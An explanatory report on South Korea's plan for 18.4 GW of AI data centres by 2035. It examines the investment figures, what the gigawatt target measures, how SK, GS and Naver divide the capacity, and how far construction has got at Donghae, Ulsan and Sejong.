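# South Korea's target of 18.4 GW of AI data centres by 2035

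## What did the government announce, and what does 18.4 GW mean?

South Korea plans to have 18.4 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2035. An AI data centre, which Korean officials call an AIDC, is a site full of computers that train and run AI models. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power, so the target sets how much electricity the centres could draw at any moment, not how many computers they would hold. The government of President Lee Jae Myung announced the figure on 29 June 2026 as part of a programme it calls the Three Mega Projects. The other two projects cover semiconductors and physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls.

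Companies are to build the data centres and raise most of the money. The state is to provide electricity, water, land, permits and tax relief, according to *Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'* (2026), a brief on the programme by the accounting firm Samil PwC.

### The briefing of 29 June 2026

Lee presented the programme in a televised briefing at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, set out the data-centre plan, and Kim Sung-whan, the climate and energy minister, set out the electricity supply for it. The chairmen of Samsung Electronics and of SK Group, the country's second-largest conglomerate, brought their own investment plans. Lee called semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres "the three pillars of our next great leap forward" (Kim, 2026, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, Associated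 Press).

The three are meant to form a loop in which factory data goes to the data centres, and the AI they produce goes back into manufacturing and robotics. According to Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026), Lee wants this loop to drive growth for the next two to three decades, and he appointed an overseer inside the presidential office to advance the projects.

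The data centres come in two phases. *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*, by the Edaily reporter Han (2026), gives the fullest account, with 8.4 GW by 2029 for about 550 trillion won and another 10 GW by 2035. SK, GS (an energy and retail conglomerate) and Naver (an internet company) share phase one, and SK has promised phase two. Reuters reported that the government aims for construction to begin by the first half of 2028, and Samil PwC expects the phase-one centres to start up in stages *from* 2029. "8.4 GW by 2029" could therefore mean that all the phase-one centres will be finished by then, or only that the first halls will be starting up.

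Lee explained the hurry by saying, "Speed is the only way to survive." Ministers at the briefing also spoke of a three-year window, but they were referring to physical AI. Bae's "golden time" was the time to become first in that field, according to a Yonhap report in APP's *Science ministry vows quadrillion-won investment in AI data centers*. The government's own English account, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), also ties the three years to physical AI. A month later, on 29 July, government and industry launched an AI Data Center Alliance, whose slogan gave data centres a "golden window" of three to five years, according to *Let's Seize the 3- to 5-Year 'Golden Window'* (Han, 2026).

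The case for data centres in particular rested more on regional standing and domestic industry. The government wants the country to become the largest AI hub in the Asia-Pacific region (Han's June report gives the date as 2030 in one place and 2035 in another). Bae described an AI data centre as a "token factory" and promised AI that every citizen could afford. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models read and write. He put the output at up to 400 trillion tokens per gigawatt, a figure that is hard to use without a time period. The government also hopes the centres will give Korean firms a market for their own AI chips, servers and cooling equipment, which they could later export.

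South Korea's data centres cluster around Seoul, and the government wants the new ones elsewhere. Kim Sung-whan promised to supply at least 8 GW of power on time to AI data centres in Chungcheong (centre), Yeongnam (south-east), Honam (south-west) and Gangwon (north-east), and to give them a separate electricity tariff. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan, speaking about chip plants, argued that the capital region was running short of power and water. Data-centre operators around Seoul also struggle to get large grid connections. Politics may also be a factor. The Associated Press noted that the south-west, which gets the new chip plants, has few large industries and has long been a base of Lee's Democratic Party.

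### Where the $880 billion comes from

Many readers outside Korea saw the programme reported as an $880 billion plan. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026), an article for The Next Web, described an investment of at least that much over a decade in chips, data centres and robots. Its figure came from Bloomberg, which had reported the sum as 1,350 trillion won.

That total is the sum of two items from the briefing. Samsung and SK Hynix, SK's chipmaker, plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory-chip plants in the south-west, and phase one of the data centres accounts for the other 550 trillion. This leaves nothing for robots or for the 10 GW of data centres in phase two, although the summary line of Dina's article pairs the $880 billion with "18.4GW of data centres". Bae separately put the cost of the full 18.4 GW at more than 1,000 trillion won by 2035. That figure includes the 550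 trillion for phase one, which leaves at least 450 trillion for phase two.

Official documents bear out both items but give a different total. Theresia's account has the 800 trillion, and it attaches the 550 trillion to the 8.4 GW of phase one. It then puts the three projects together at 1,558 trillion won, which is 208 trillion more than the headline. Two further items explain about half of the gap:

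- 81 trillion won for plants in Chungcheong to make and package high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors. This appears in the government's statement as summarised in MLex's *South Korea unveils three mega-projects to drive AI-era industrial growth* (2026).
- 30 trillion won over 15 years for next-generation chips, which the Herald reporter Bae (2026), in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, lists beside the other three.

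The four items come to 1,461 trillion won, the total that Samil PwC gives for the government's announcement.

The last 97 trillion won is harder to account for. Theresia writes of money to transform three provincial regions, which suggests that officials added up investment by region. Lee (2026) does this in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a summary from Pusan National University that includes some later company announcements, and reaches 896 trillion won for the south-west, 392 trillion for Chungcheong and 312 trillion for Yeongnam. The total of 1,600 trillion includes batteries, displays and other projects outside the three megaprojects. It is close enough to the announced total to make a regional count plausible, but doesn't prove that officials used one.

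Much larger totals also circulated. Yang (2026) reported nearly 5,000 trillion won ($3.25 trillion) in *South Korea unveils massive tech projects*, a China Daily article. Adding up everything Samsung and SK say they will invest in South Korea gives a total of about that size. Samil PwC calculated 4,755 trillion won this way, but warned that the sum includes some existing investments and overlaps with the government's figures. Samsung's *Future Business‧Management Plan* (2026), a regulatory filing from the same day, covers about 2,450 trillion won of investment from 2026 to 2040, but most of that is for chips, so it is a poor guide to what the mega projects cost.

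The government announced no spending figure for physical AI at the briefing. Reuters's list of the day's commitments gives only targets for it, such as humanoid robots on the market in 2028 and first place in the world by 2030. Theresia's account mentions "bold fiscal investment" without a number. In September, Financial News (2026) reported a government spending plan with 3.1 trillion won for physical AI, alongside a 2.6 trillion won special account for semiconductors. The public money for physical AI is about 0.2 per cent of the 1,350 trillion won that headlines said would pay for robots. Hyundai Motor Group and others are also to invest in a robot plant at Saemangeum on the west coast.

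The Herald's Bae puts the government's annual budget at about 728 trillion won. Phase one of the data centres alone would cost three-quarters of that, which is why the plans are mainly the companies' own, with state support.

Dollar figures from different months of 2026 are hard to compare because the won rose sharply in the second half of the year. Reuters converted at 1,542.9 won to the dollar on 29 June. The rate was 1,337.9 on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Won Strengthens for Second Session* (2026), and 1,321.3 on 3 December, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korean won hits 26-month high against US dollar* (2026).

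| Amount in won | What it pays for | At the 29 June rate | At the 27 November rate | At the 3 December rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 trillion | Phase one, 8.4 GW | $356bn | $411bn | $416bn |
| 800 trillion | Four chip plants | $519bn | $598bn | $605bn |
| 1,000 trillion | All 18.4 GW (a minimum) | $648bn | $747bn | $757bn |
| 1,350 trillion | The "$880 billion" | $875bn | $1,009bn | $1,022bn |

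The same sum in won bought about 15 per cent more dollars in late November than in June, so a December article could call the $880 billion package a trillion-dollar one even if the amount in won had not changed.

### Power, energy and what a site draws

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. The total it uses over a year is energy, usually measured at this scale in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. A real 1 GW site uses somewhat less, because computers sometimes sit idle and operators shut equipment down for repair. The load factor measures this difference as the average power drawn divided by the maximum.

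Only part of a data centre's power reaches the computers, and engineers call that part the IT load. The rest goes to cooling, lighting and security, and to losses in the transformers and batteries between the grid and the servers. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power used by the whole site divided by the power used by its computers. At a PUE of 1.3, every 100 MW of computing needs another 30 MW for overhead. Seo (서, 2026), in *한국 AI 데이터센터 산업의 현재와 투자 방향*, a Samil PwC presentation on the Korean industry, lists reasons to lower PUE, including smaller electricity bills and the difficulty of getting grid capacity around Seoul. A site with a lower PUE can run more computers on the same grid connection.

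A data centre's power connection also has a size, which can be given as contracted power or receiving capacity. Contracted power is the most a customer may draw under its supply contract, and receiving capacity is the most that the site's own intake equipment can handle. Both usually exceed what the site draws on an ordinary day. One data centre at Yongin, south of Seoul, has 100 MW of receiving capacity and an IT load of 64 MW, according to The Asia Business Daily's *64MW IT Load and 100MW Power Receiving Capacity Secured*. The Macquarie Korea Infrastructure Fund lists its centre at Hanam, also near Seoul, with a total capacity of 40 MW and a target IT load of 25.44 MW. In both cases, the computers account for about 64 per cent of the larger number, and overhead and spare margin make up the rest. The computers' share might be higher at a new AI site with more efficient cooling.

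Grid planners care most about peak demand, the highest power that the whole country draws at one time in a year. A data centre runs day and night, so it will be drawing heavily when the peak comes. It adds to the peak only the power it is actually drawing at that time, which can be well below its contracted power.

Assuming a load factor of 80 per cent, a site that draws at most 1 GW draws 0.8 GW on average and uses about 7 TWh a year (0.8 GW × 8,760 hours). Assuming a PUE of 1.3, the computers use 5.4 TWh of that. These figures change if "1 GW" describes something other than the whole site's maximum draw. The table shows the results for three readings under the same assumptions, and the first also uses the 64 per cent ratio from Yongin and Hanam.

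| If "1 GW" means | Computers (IT load) | Most the whole site draws | Energy in a year | Energy in a year for 18.4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the grid connection | 0.64 GW | 0.83 GW | 5.8 TWh | 107 TWh |
| The most the whole site draws | 0.77 GW | 1.00 GW | 7.0 TWh | 129 TWh |
| The IT load | 1.00 GW | 1.30 GW | 9.1 TWh | 168 TWh |

The highest reading of the full target is more than 50% above the lowest, a gap of about 60 TWh a year. This gap comes entirely from what "gigawatt" refers to.

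### Which gigawatts did the government mean?

The published accounts of the briefing don't show which row of the table the figure belongs to. Theresia reports a "combined capacity of 8.4 gigawatts", and Han refers to AIDC capacity.

Two weak pieces of evidence suggest that the figures refer to the power of the whole site, not just the IT load. Samil PwC lists 8.4 and 18.4 GW under "total power capacity", beside 2.57 GW for the data centres running today. But the firm credits press reports and its own research for that table, so the heading may only be its interpretation of the news. Kim Sung-whan also promised at least 8 GW of supply, which nearly covers phase one if the sites draw 8.4 GW from the grid. If 8.4 GW were the IT load, the sites would need about 10.9 GW at a PUE of 1.3, far more than the minimum the minister promised. However, "at least 8" is a round number from a speech, so this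 comparison is only rough.

One of the builders has openly left the question open. GS broke ground on 28 November on a campus at Donghae, on the east coast, which makes up 2.4 GW of phase one. As Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reported, the listing of GS AI Infrastructure, the company that GS set up for the project, calls its 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW figures plan-scale values. It does not define them as grid intake, IT load or UPS capacity. (UPS stands for uninterruptible power supply, the batteries that keep servers running when the grid fails.)

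If Donghae's 2.4 GW is the grid connection, the campus would hold about 1.5 GW of computers at the Yongin and Hanam ratio. If it is the IT load, the campus would draw up to 3.1 GW at a PUE of 1.3 and would need extra power stations and lines. SK and Naver may not count capacity the way GS does, in which case the 8.4 GW total combines different measures. The same ambiguity makes it unclear how to judge in 2035 whether the country has met its target. On the most generous reading, grid connections totalling 18.4 GW would be enough, and they would supply roughly 12 GW of computers.

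## Who has promised to build how much, where and by when?

Three companies account for the whole 18.4 GW. SK Group has by far the largest share, GS has one campus on the east coast, and Naver has a single gigawatt in the centre of the country. Edaily's Han reported how the June briefing divided up phase one:

| Company | Where | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| SK Group | Ulsan | 1 GW |
| SK Group | Daegu and North Gyeongsang | 2 GW |
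| SK Group | Honam | 1 GW |
| SK Group | Central region | 1 GW |
| GS | Gangwon | 2.4 GW |
| Naver | Central region (Sejong and elsewhere) | 1 GW |
| **Total** | | **8.4 GW** |

Ulsan, Daegu and North Gyeongsang are all in Yeongnam, the south-east, which gets 3 GW in total. Gangwon gets 2.4 GW, the central region 2 GW, Honam 1 GW and the Seoul area none.

Phase two is much simpler, because SK is to build all 10 GW of it.

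The brief from Samil PwC differs from these figures in two places. A table in the brief puts all of SK's 5 GW at Ulsan, which is probably shorthand. ZDNet Korea's *AI 데이터센터 국가전략사업화 시동* (Han [한], 2026) describes the 5 GW as spread across several regional hubs, including Ulsan. A map in the brief also shows an extra 2 GW for SK in Gangwon. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the map's labels add up to 10.4 GW, while the brief gives the total as 8.4 GW.

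Samsung is not part of the allocation, which adds up to 18.4 GW without the company's planned data centres. Its chairman said at the briefing that Samsung would develop AI data centres for the group's own use around Gumi, a city in North Gyeongsang, according to Bizhankook's *Government Provides Infrastructure, Samsung and SK Provide Investment* (2026).

### SK's 15 GW is part of the 18.4 GW

SK describes its own plan as 15 GW. That is its 5 GW in phase one plus its 10 GW in phase two. With the other two companies, it gives the national target:

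15 GW (SK) + 2.4 GW (GS) + 1 GW (Naver) = 18.4 GW

The 18.4 GW target includes the 15 GW. SK Telecom, the group's phone company, published a statement about the 15 GW on 5 July without mentioning the larger target, so readers could mistakenly add the two figures and get 33.4 GW. Phase two would add 10 GW, but Korean accounts tend to describe it as an expansion "to 15 GW", which can sound like 15 GW of new capacity.

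SK agreed to handle 15 GW of the government's 18.4 GW, according to *Global AIDC Competition* (Yun, 2026), an Edaily article published the day after the briefing. *SK "영남에 140조 투자"* (Lee [이], 2026), a Segye Ilbo article, describes SK's spending in Yeongnam as part of the Three Mega Projects.

The investment figures also overlap. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, put the group's data-centre investment at about 1,000 trillion won, as Ko (고, 2026) reported in *SK, '2100조 투자' 승부수*. Most of the government's total of more than 1,000 trillion won is therefore money that SK has or hopes to raise, and adding the two sums would count it twice.

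SK accounts for about 82 per cent of the full target but 60 per cent of phase one, because GS and Naver contribute only to that phase. If SK fell 23 per cent short of its 15 GW, the shortfall would equal everything GS and Naver have promised between them.

Within SK, the work falls mainly to SK Telecom. In July it created a subsidiary called SK Hyper to find sites, build substations, sign up customers and run the data centres, according to Converge Digest's *SK Hyper Plans 15GW Data Center Build in Korea* (2026). The national target therefore depends heavily on a new company.

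SK's promise is also less firm than the government's target assumes. SK Telecom's figure is "up to" 15 GW. Chey said at the briefing that SK would take account of power, water and land for the second 10 GW, and The Korea Times' *SK Telecom plans 15GW AI data center buildout across Korea by 2035* (2026) reported that the company would pace its investment with demand and financing. These conditions are sensible for a company, but the government counts all 15 GW towards its 18.4 GW, so its target relies on SK building the maximum.

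SK Telecom's statement ends with a warning that its plans are "not guarantees of future performance", and lists customer demand, financing and power among the risks. Companies with shares listed in New York routinely publish warnings like this, so it is weak evidence of how confident SK Telecom is. The conditions that Chey and the company attached to phase two are better evidence.

### How SK's list of regions changed

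SK described the locations of its first 5 GW differently at the end of June, in early July and in late July.

| Region | June allocation | SK Telecom, 5 July | SK Hyper, late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-east (Yeongnam) | 3 GW, of which Ulsan 1 GW | Over 2 GW, starting at Ulsan | Ulsan first, at gigawatt scale |
| South-west (Honam) | 1 GW | 1 GW | A gigawatt-scale campus |
| Centre (Chungcheong) | 1 GW | Not listed | A gigawatt-scale campus |
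| **Total** | **5 GW** | **5 GW** | **5 GW** |

The regional figures in the 5 July statement don't add up to its total. "Over 2 GW" and 1 GW make a little more than 3 GW, which leaves almost 2 GW without a location. The central region probably accounts for 1 GW of that, since it was in the June allocation and appears again in the plans for SK Hyper.

On 3 July, at a briefing in the southern city of Jinju, SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, said that the company would build "over 2 GW" in Yeongnam, the south-east, and invest about 140 trillion won there, including money from abroad. The iNews24 article *정재헌 SKT 대표 "영남권에 2GW 이상 AIDC 구축"* (Seo [서], 2026) gives this as the cost of the whole Yeongnam plan, with Ulsan as its first gigawatt. "Over 2 GW" could mean the 3 GW from June, but the budget suggests a smaller number. SK Telecom estimates that 1 GW costs about 70 trillion won, so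 140 trillion would pay for about 2 GW.

If so, the south-east's share fell by about 1 GW between 29 June and 3 July, and that gigawatt has not been assigned to any region. Alternatively, the 140 trillion won may cover only the part of the plan that SK could already describe. The total stayed at 5 GW throughout, so SK probably hadn't cut the plan and was still deciding where to build.

SK Telecom also plans to open an "AI factory" with the chip designer Nvidia in 2027 and expand it to gigawatt scale. The 5 July statement does not specify its location or whether it counts towards the 5 GW.

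### Four-fifths of the target has no named site

The plans name three cities: Ulsan for SK, Donghae for GS and Sejong for Naver.

Donghae is the clearest case, because GS intends to put its whole 2.4 GW there. Ulsan is almost as clear. SK is building a 100 MW data centre there with Amazon Web Services and plans to expand the site to 1 GW. In September, Chey told reporters that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that an announcement would follow soon (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*, Korea Times). He meant the size of the planned expansion, which SK was still discussing with foreign technology companies.

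Sejong covers only a small part of the gigawatt Naver has promised. Naver, Nvidia and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield raised the planned size of an AI facility at GAK Sejong, Naver's large existing data centre there, from 55 MW to 200 MW, as Telecompaper reported in *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW*. If the 200 MW counts towards Naver's promise, the government's plan gives the location of the other 800 MW only as an additional site.

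About 3.6 GW of phase one is planned for named sites: 2.4 GW at Donghae, 1 GW at Ulsan and 0.2 GW at Sejong. The companies gave only a region when they announced the remaining 4.8 GW. Most of this is SK's capacity in Honam, the centre of the country, and Daegu and North Gyeongsang.

Phase two had even less detail, with no list of sites or regions. SK described it as a nationwide expansion. Phase two's 10 GW and the 4.8 GW add up to 14.8 GW without a named site, or 80 per cent of the full target.

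According to Edaily's Han, Chey said SK would build its first 5 GW in regions where it had already secured power and land. But six days later SK Telecom said it still had to consider site selection, power supply and anchor tenants (large customers whose long contracts help a data centre to raise money), and SK Hyper's first task is to secure sites. Chey may have meant only that suitable land and power were available in those regions, not that SK had already secured them.

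### 2029 means different things to the government and the companies

The government's press release has the country building all of phase one by 2029, according to a second article from Bizhankook. The companies' schedules are looser:

| Company | Promised for phase one | The company's own timing |
|---|---|---|
| SK | 5 GW | 100 MW at Ulsan in late 2027, and the full 5 GW in stages *starting* in 2029 |
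| GS | 2.4 GW | First 1.2 GW fully operational in 2029, with another 1.2 GW to follow |
| Naver | 1 GW | 1 GW "in the long term" |

Yun wrote on 30 June that SK would build 5 GW by 2029. Within a week, SK Telecom said it would open the 5 GW in stages from 2029, but gave no year for the last stage. Its only firm date is for the first 100 MW at Ulsan, which it aims to start running in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *SK, 영남에 140조 투입해 'AI 경부고속도로' 구축* (2026).

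SK launched its Ulsan project as a 100 MW facility. When President Lee visited the site in June 2025, SK aimed to complete it in 2029 with 60,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, as Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Top 3 Powerhouse Pledge Begins* (2025). A year later, 2029 also became the target date for a national programme 84 times the size of that project.

Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026) reported that the 1.2 GW on which GS broke ground in November should be fully operational in 2029. This is the first half of the 2.4 GW campus that GS promised in June, according to Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea* (2026). If the first half takes until 2029, the second is more likely to open in 2030 or later.

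Naver's date is the vaguest. Yun describes 1 GW as the company's long-term aim, while the government counts it towards 2029.

On these schedules, only GS's first 1.2 GW and SK's first 100 MW have definite dates in 2029 or earlier. Together they come to about 1.3 GW, or 15 per cent of phase one. More will probably open in 2029, since SK plans to start opening its other capacity that year and Naver may have its 200 MW running. But the companies' plans do not add up to 8.4 GW by the end of 2029.

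The dates could be reconciled if 2029 is the deadline for investing the money, not for opening the data centres. Herald Business reports that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon spoke of *investing* 550 trillion won by 2029, which he said would buy 8.4 GW of capacity. Companies could have spent most of the money by then and still have data halls to open. This reading fits the press release less well, since it says the country will build 8.4 GW by that year.

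Phase two has only one date, 2035, which the government and SK agree on. Meeting it would be difficult because SK would have to open 15 GW in the seven years from 2029 to 2035, an average of more than 2 GW a year. That yearly average is about 21 times the size of the first stage at Ulsan. Any delay in phase one would raise it.

### Why the sites are outside the Seoul area

Bae told the June briefing that building data centres in every region would help local economies as well as the AI industry. The official English account by Theresia gives "balanced regional development" as the reason for putting phase one in the provinces. Yun also cites the chosen regions' plentiful power and land. Large sites there would also give the country a reason to strengthen the regional grids.

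The policy works partly by making it harder to build near Seoul. A large electricity user must pass a grid impact assessment, an official review of its effect on the power network, before it can connect. In November the climate and energy ministry moved to raise the pass mark for data centres in the Seoul area from 70 points to 75, according to the Electronic Times article *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* (이, 2026). The higher mark also applies to projects already awaiting a decision on their assessments. Data-centre companies objected that it was unfair to set a stricter standard for one industry.

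For data centres outside the capital region, the government plans faster grid assessments and will publish which 345-kilovolt substations have spare capacity. This should help developers avoid choosing sites that can't get a connection. The ministry also wants electricity prices to vary by region, in addition to the separate tariff for AI data centres, according to Bizhankook.

Other incentives are less specific to data centres. The Herald's Bae describes plans for "enterprise-type advanced cities", with sites tailored to companies, more housing and schools, and fast transport that would put major hubs within an hour of each other. Developing an industrial complex has often taken more than ten years, and the government wants to cut that time by more than half. Faster land development could help SK a great deal. Housing and schools matter more to chip plants than to data centres, because chip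 plants employ far more people.

The regions differ in what they can offer:

- **Gangwon** has power stations. Korea Pro reports that GS cited the area's abundant electricity generation.
- **Ulsan** has heavy industry. Chey wants to use the city as a testing ground for AI in manufacturing.
- **Daegu and North Gyeongsang** are to become a centre for robots and other physical AI, which the data centres would support.
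- **The centre** has Naver's existing site at Sejong. A policy committee also gave Chungcheong the role of a science hub in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *New Administration to Establish Industry-Specific AI Centers* (2025).
- **Honam** was to specialise in energy under the same 2025 plan, and the government expects renewable and nuclear power to supply much of the new industry there.

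The 2025 plan called for one very large AI cluster in the middle of the country, linked to smaller centres that would each serve a local industry. The 2026 allocation instead gives Yeongnam the largest share of phase one and the middle of the country less than a quarter.

How much Ulsan's industrial base matters will depend on the customers. A carmaker or shipyard might want computers nearby to run its robots, but SK Telecom intends to use its south-eastern cluster to attract large foreign technology companies. Those companies have less reason to care about nearby factories, and would probably choose a site for its reliable power, price and opening date.

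The suggestion that politics influenced the choice of region is about the chip plants in Honam, where Lee's party is strong. The data-centre allocation doesn't follow the same pattern. Honam gets 1 GW, the least of the four regions, while Daegu and North Gyeongsang, where conservative parties have long been strongest, get 2 GW.

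## How far has building got?

Construction has begun at Ulsan and Donghae, two of the three sites the companies have named. About 100 MW is being built at each site, although the ceremony at Donghae in November marked the start of a 1.2 GW project.

### Donghae has permits for its first 100 MW

GS founded GS AI Infrastructure on 11 June 2026 and broke ground on its gigawatt-scale data centre on 28 November, 장 (2026) reported in *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"*. No other data centre of that scale in the mega projects had started construction by then.

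In July GS signed an agreement with Gangwon province and the city of Donghae to build on the Bukpyeong 2 industrial estate. The first order Gangwon's governor, Woo Sang-ho, signed on taking office was to set up a task force for AI data centres, according to 배 (2026), in *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공*. Woo's principle was that companies should concentrate on investing while the province handled the administration. He promised water, electricity and fast permits, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026).

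Electricity was a large part of the site's appeal. GS already had generating capacity nearby, but was using 30 per cent of it in July because new transmission lines were late. A large customer next door could use power that the existing lines can't carry to other regions. GS also liked the possibility of eventually cooling the computers with sea water, but has not announced a cooling design.

The project needed a grid impact assessment, a change to the estate's management plan and a building permit. 배 reports that the province helped GS get all three in time for construction to start within five months of the agreement. The grid assessment took less than three months, and the city granted the building permit in October, according to Korean press reports that Voltgrid News collected.

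That building permit is for 100 MW. Seoul Economic Daily, one of the papers that Voltgrid News drew on, reported that work began on a 100 MW part with both building and power permits. So GS has permission to build about a twelfth of the 1.2 GW in the headlines, and a twenty-fourth of the whole campus. It is unclear whether the grid assessment covered more than those 100 MW. If it didn't, GS will need another assessment for the rest.

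GS has divided the campus as follows:

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 100 MW | Second quarter of 2028 | Under construction |
| Rest of the first half | 1,100 MW | 2029 | Part of the project begun in November, no permits reported |
| Second half | 1,200 MW | 2030 | Announced |

GS plans to build the first half on two pieces of land, with 700 MW on about 80,000 pyeong (about 260,000 square metres) at Bukpyeong and 500 MW on what 장 describes only as additional land. The first 100 MW is presumably part of the 700 MW, since GS held the ceremony at Bukpyeong.

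Land may become a constraint. In July w.media reported a site of 231,000 square metres for a 2.4 GW campus. By November GS was planning to use about 264,000 square metres for 700 MW alone. At that density the full campus would need about 900,000 square metres, more than three times the Bukpyeong site. Taller buildings would reduce the land needed, and GS may already have options on other land.

The schedule has also slipped by a year in five months, even though the permits for the first block came quickly. In June, GS planned to finish the first 1.2 GW by 2028 and the second by 2029, according to Han (2026), in *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort*, and the July agreement had the same dates. By the groundbreaking, the first half was due in 2029 and the second in 2030.

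The one-year delay at Donghae has a large effect on the national target, though it is short for a project of this size. The government counts all 2.4 GW at Donghae towards its 2029 total, but on GS's current schedule half of that will open after 2029. The country could therefore open at most 7.2 GW by the end of 2029, even if SK and Naver deliver everything they have promised.

Voltgrid News found no named power source, supply arrangement, transmission upgrade, tenant, GPU supplier or financing partner in the reports of the Donghae groundbreaking. President Lee said at the ceremony that the centre would "serve as a catalyst for attracting early investment from global companies", according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). This suggests that the government expects at least some customers to come after construction has started.

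GS plans to run an underground power line from the Bukpyeong substation to the data centre, and it moved the route away from the town's five-day market after consulting residents. The substation connection suggests that at least some of the electricity will come through the grid, not directly from GS's own power station.

GS has also signed memoranda of understanding with possible suppliers and partners, which would help with equipment, design and operation. 장 lists LS Electric, the steelmaker Posco, the phone company LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies. Such memoranda usually come before firm orders, so they are only modest evidence of progress.

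GS estimates that building the first half will take a cumulative total of about 70,000 workers and running it will take about 1,000, counting indirect jobs. GS has agreed to hire a minimum share of local people for some of the construction work, and universities in Gangwon will run training courses with its staff.

### Ulsan is further along, but began before the target

SK and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing company, launched their Ulsan project in June 2025, a year before the government announced the 18.4 GW target. SK announced the groundbreaking on 29 August 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for 'SK AI Data Center Ulsan'*.

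The first stage is a 103 MW data centre, which SK usually rounds to 100 MW. Each rack (a frame that holds a stack of servers) will draw 20 to 40 kilowatts or more, compared with 5 to 10 in an ordinary data centre. This produces too much heat for air cooling alone, so SK will also use water. A nearby gas-fired power plant owned by an SK company can supply the electricity.

Workers were still excavating the Ulsan site in late October 2025, according to a Maeil Business report carried by LatestLY. The centre was still under construction when Chey visited on 10 September 2026 (The Korea Herald, *SK Group chief visits AI data center under construction in Ulsan*, 2026).

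SK's dates for the first stage are easy to misread. The original schedule had about 40 MW running by November 2027 and all 103 MW by February 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan*. That first part is a separate 41 MW building. But Korean reports in 2026 gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the starting date for the first 100 MW.

SK may have brought the later buildings forward by more than a year, or the 2027 date may be only for the first building of a 100 MW site. The second seems more likely, because Lee reported in The Korea Times in September that the centre would *start* operating in the second half of 2027. That matches the original date for the first 41 MW, which suggests the project was still on schedule.

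The plan to expand the site to 1 GW has become firmer over time:

- **June 2025:** SK was considering 1 GW for the future, according to Asia Business Daily.
- **August 2025:** SK Telecom signed a memorandum with the city that included plans for a gigawatt-scale cluster.
- **November 2025:** SK's leaders said at the company's AI conference that Ulsan would support 1 GW. Telecoms Tech News noted that the effect on the construction schedule was unclear.
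- **June 2026:** The government counted 1 GW at Ulsan towards phase one.
- **September 2026:** Talks on the other 900 MW were well advanced but not finished, according to 김 (2026), in *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"*.

SK will need more land to reach 1 GW. The Asia Business Daily's *Ulsan, the 'Home of SK'...Laying the Groundwork for a Quantum Leap* describes a former SK Chemicals site and a plan to acquire adjacent plots for the expansion. The original 103 MW was planned for 36,000 square metres. At that density, 1 GW would need about 350,000 square metres. The October 2025 report put the site at 66,000 square metres, so SK may have already added some land.

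### Sejong has funding and an early opening date

Naver could be the first of the three companies to open capacity that counts towards the target. It plans to add an "AI factory" (Nvidia's term for a data centre that uses its chips and designs throughout) at GAK Sejong. Han reported in June that Naver would build 55 MW in the first half of 2027 and expand it to 200 MW by 2028.

Naver's June plan had already included the 200 MW that it announced with Nvidia and Brookfield on 25 July. The July announcement mainly added funding, with Brookfield agreeing to provide up to $9 billion of a $10 billion project, according to NAVER (2026). Naver said the deals had moved the business into "a robust execution phase".

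The 200 MW would hold roughly 100,000 GPUs, according to NVIDIA. That is about 2 kW per GPU, including cooling and everything else on the site. Ulsan plans 103 MW for 60,000 GPUs, or about 1.7 kW each. If the other sites resemble these two, the 8.4 GW in phase one would hold four to five million GPUs.

Naver's July announcement covered money and equipment but not the start of construction. Naver may well have started work since then, because the first 55 MW should open by mid-2027. Extending an existing campus is also easier than building on an empty site. But Naver has funded only a fifth of the gigawatt it promised.

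### SK Hyper has to find sites for most of SK's share

SK's other 4 GW of phase one, outside Ulsan, is at a much earlier stage. SK Telecom was still choosing sites for it in early July, and later that month it founded a wholly owned subsidiary, SK Hyper, to do that work. SK Hyper is also to build and run substations that reduce high-voltage electricity to a voltage data centres can use. Its first chief executive, Chung Suk-geun, also leads SK Telecom's AI business and a new division that coordinates data-centre work across SK Group.

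The division reports directly to SK Telecom's chief executive, which should help when a project needs land, gas, construction and chips from different SK companies. Converge Digest called the founding of SK Hyper "an organizational milestone rather than a change in strategy". That seems right, because the founding put a company in charge of the 15 GW plan but added no sites or customers.

SK Telecom will give SK Hyper up to 750 billion won in stages through 2030, about 1 per cent of what SK Telecom expects a single gigawatt to cost. That amount suits early work such as land deposits, engineering studies and perhaps some substation equipment. Other investors will have to pay for most of the construction.

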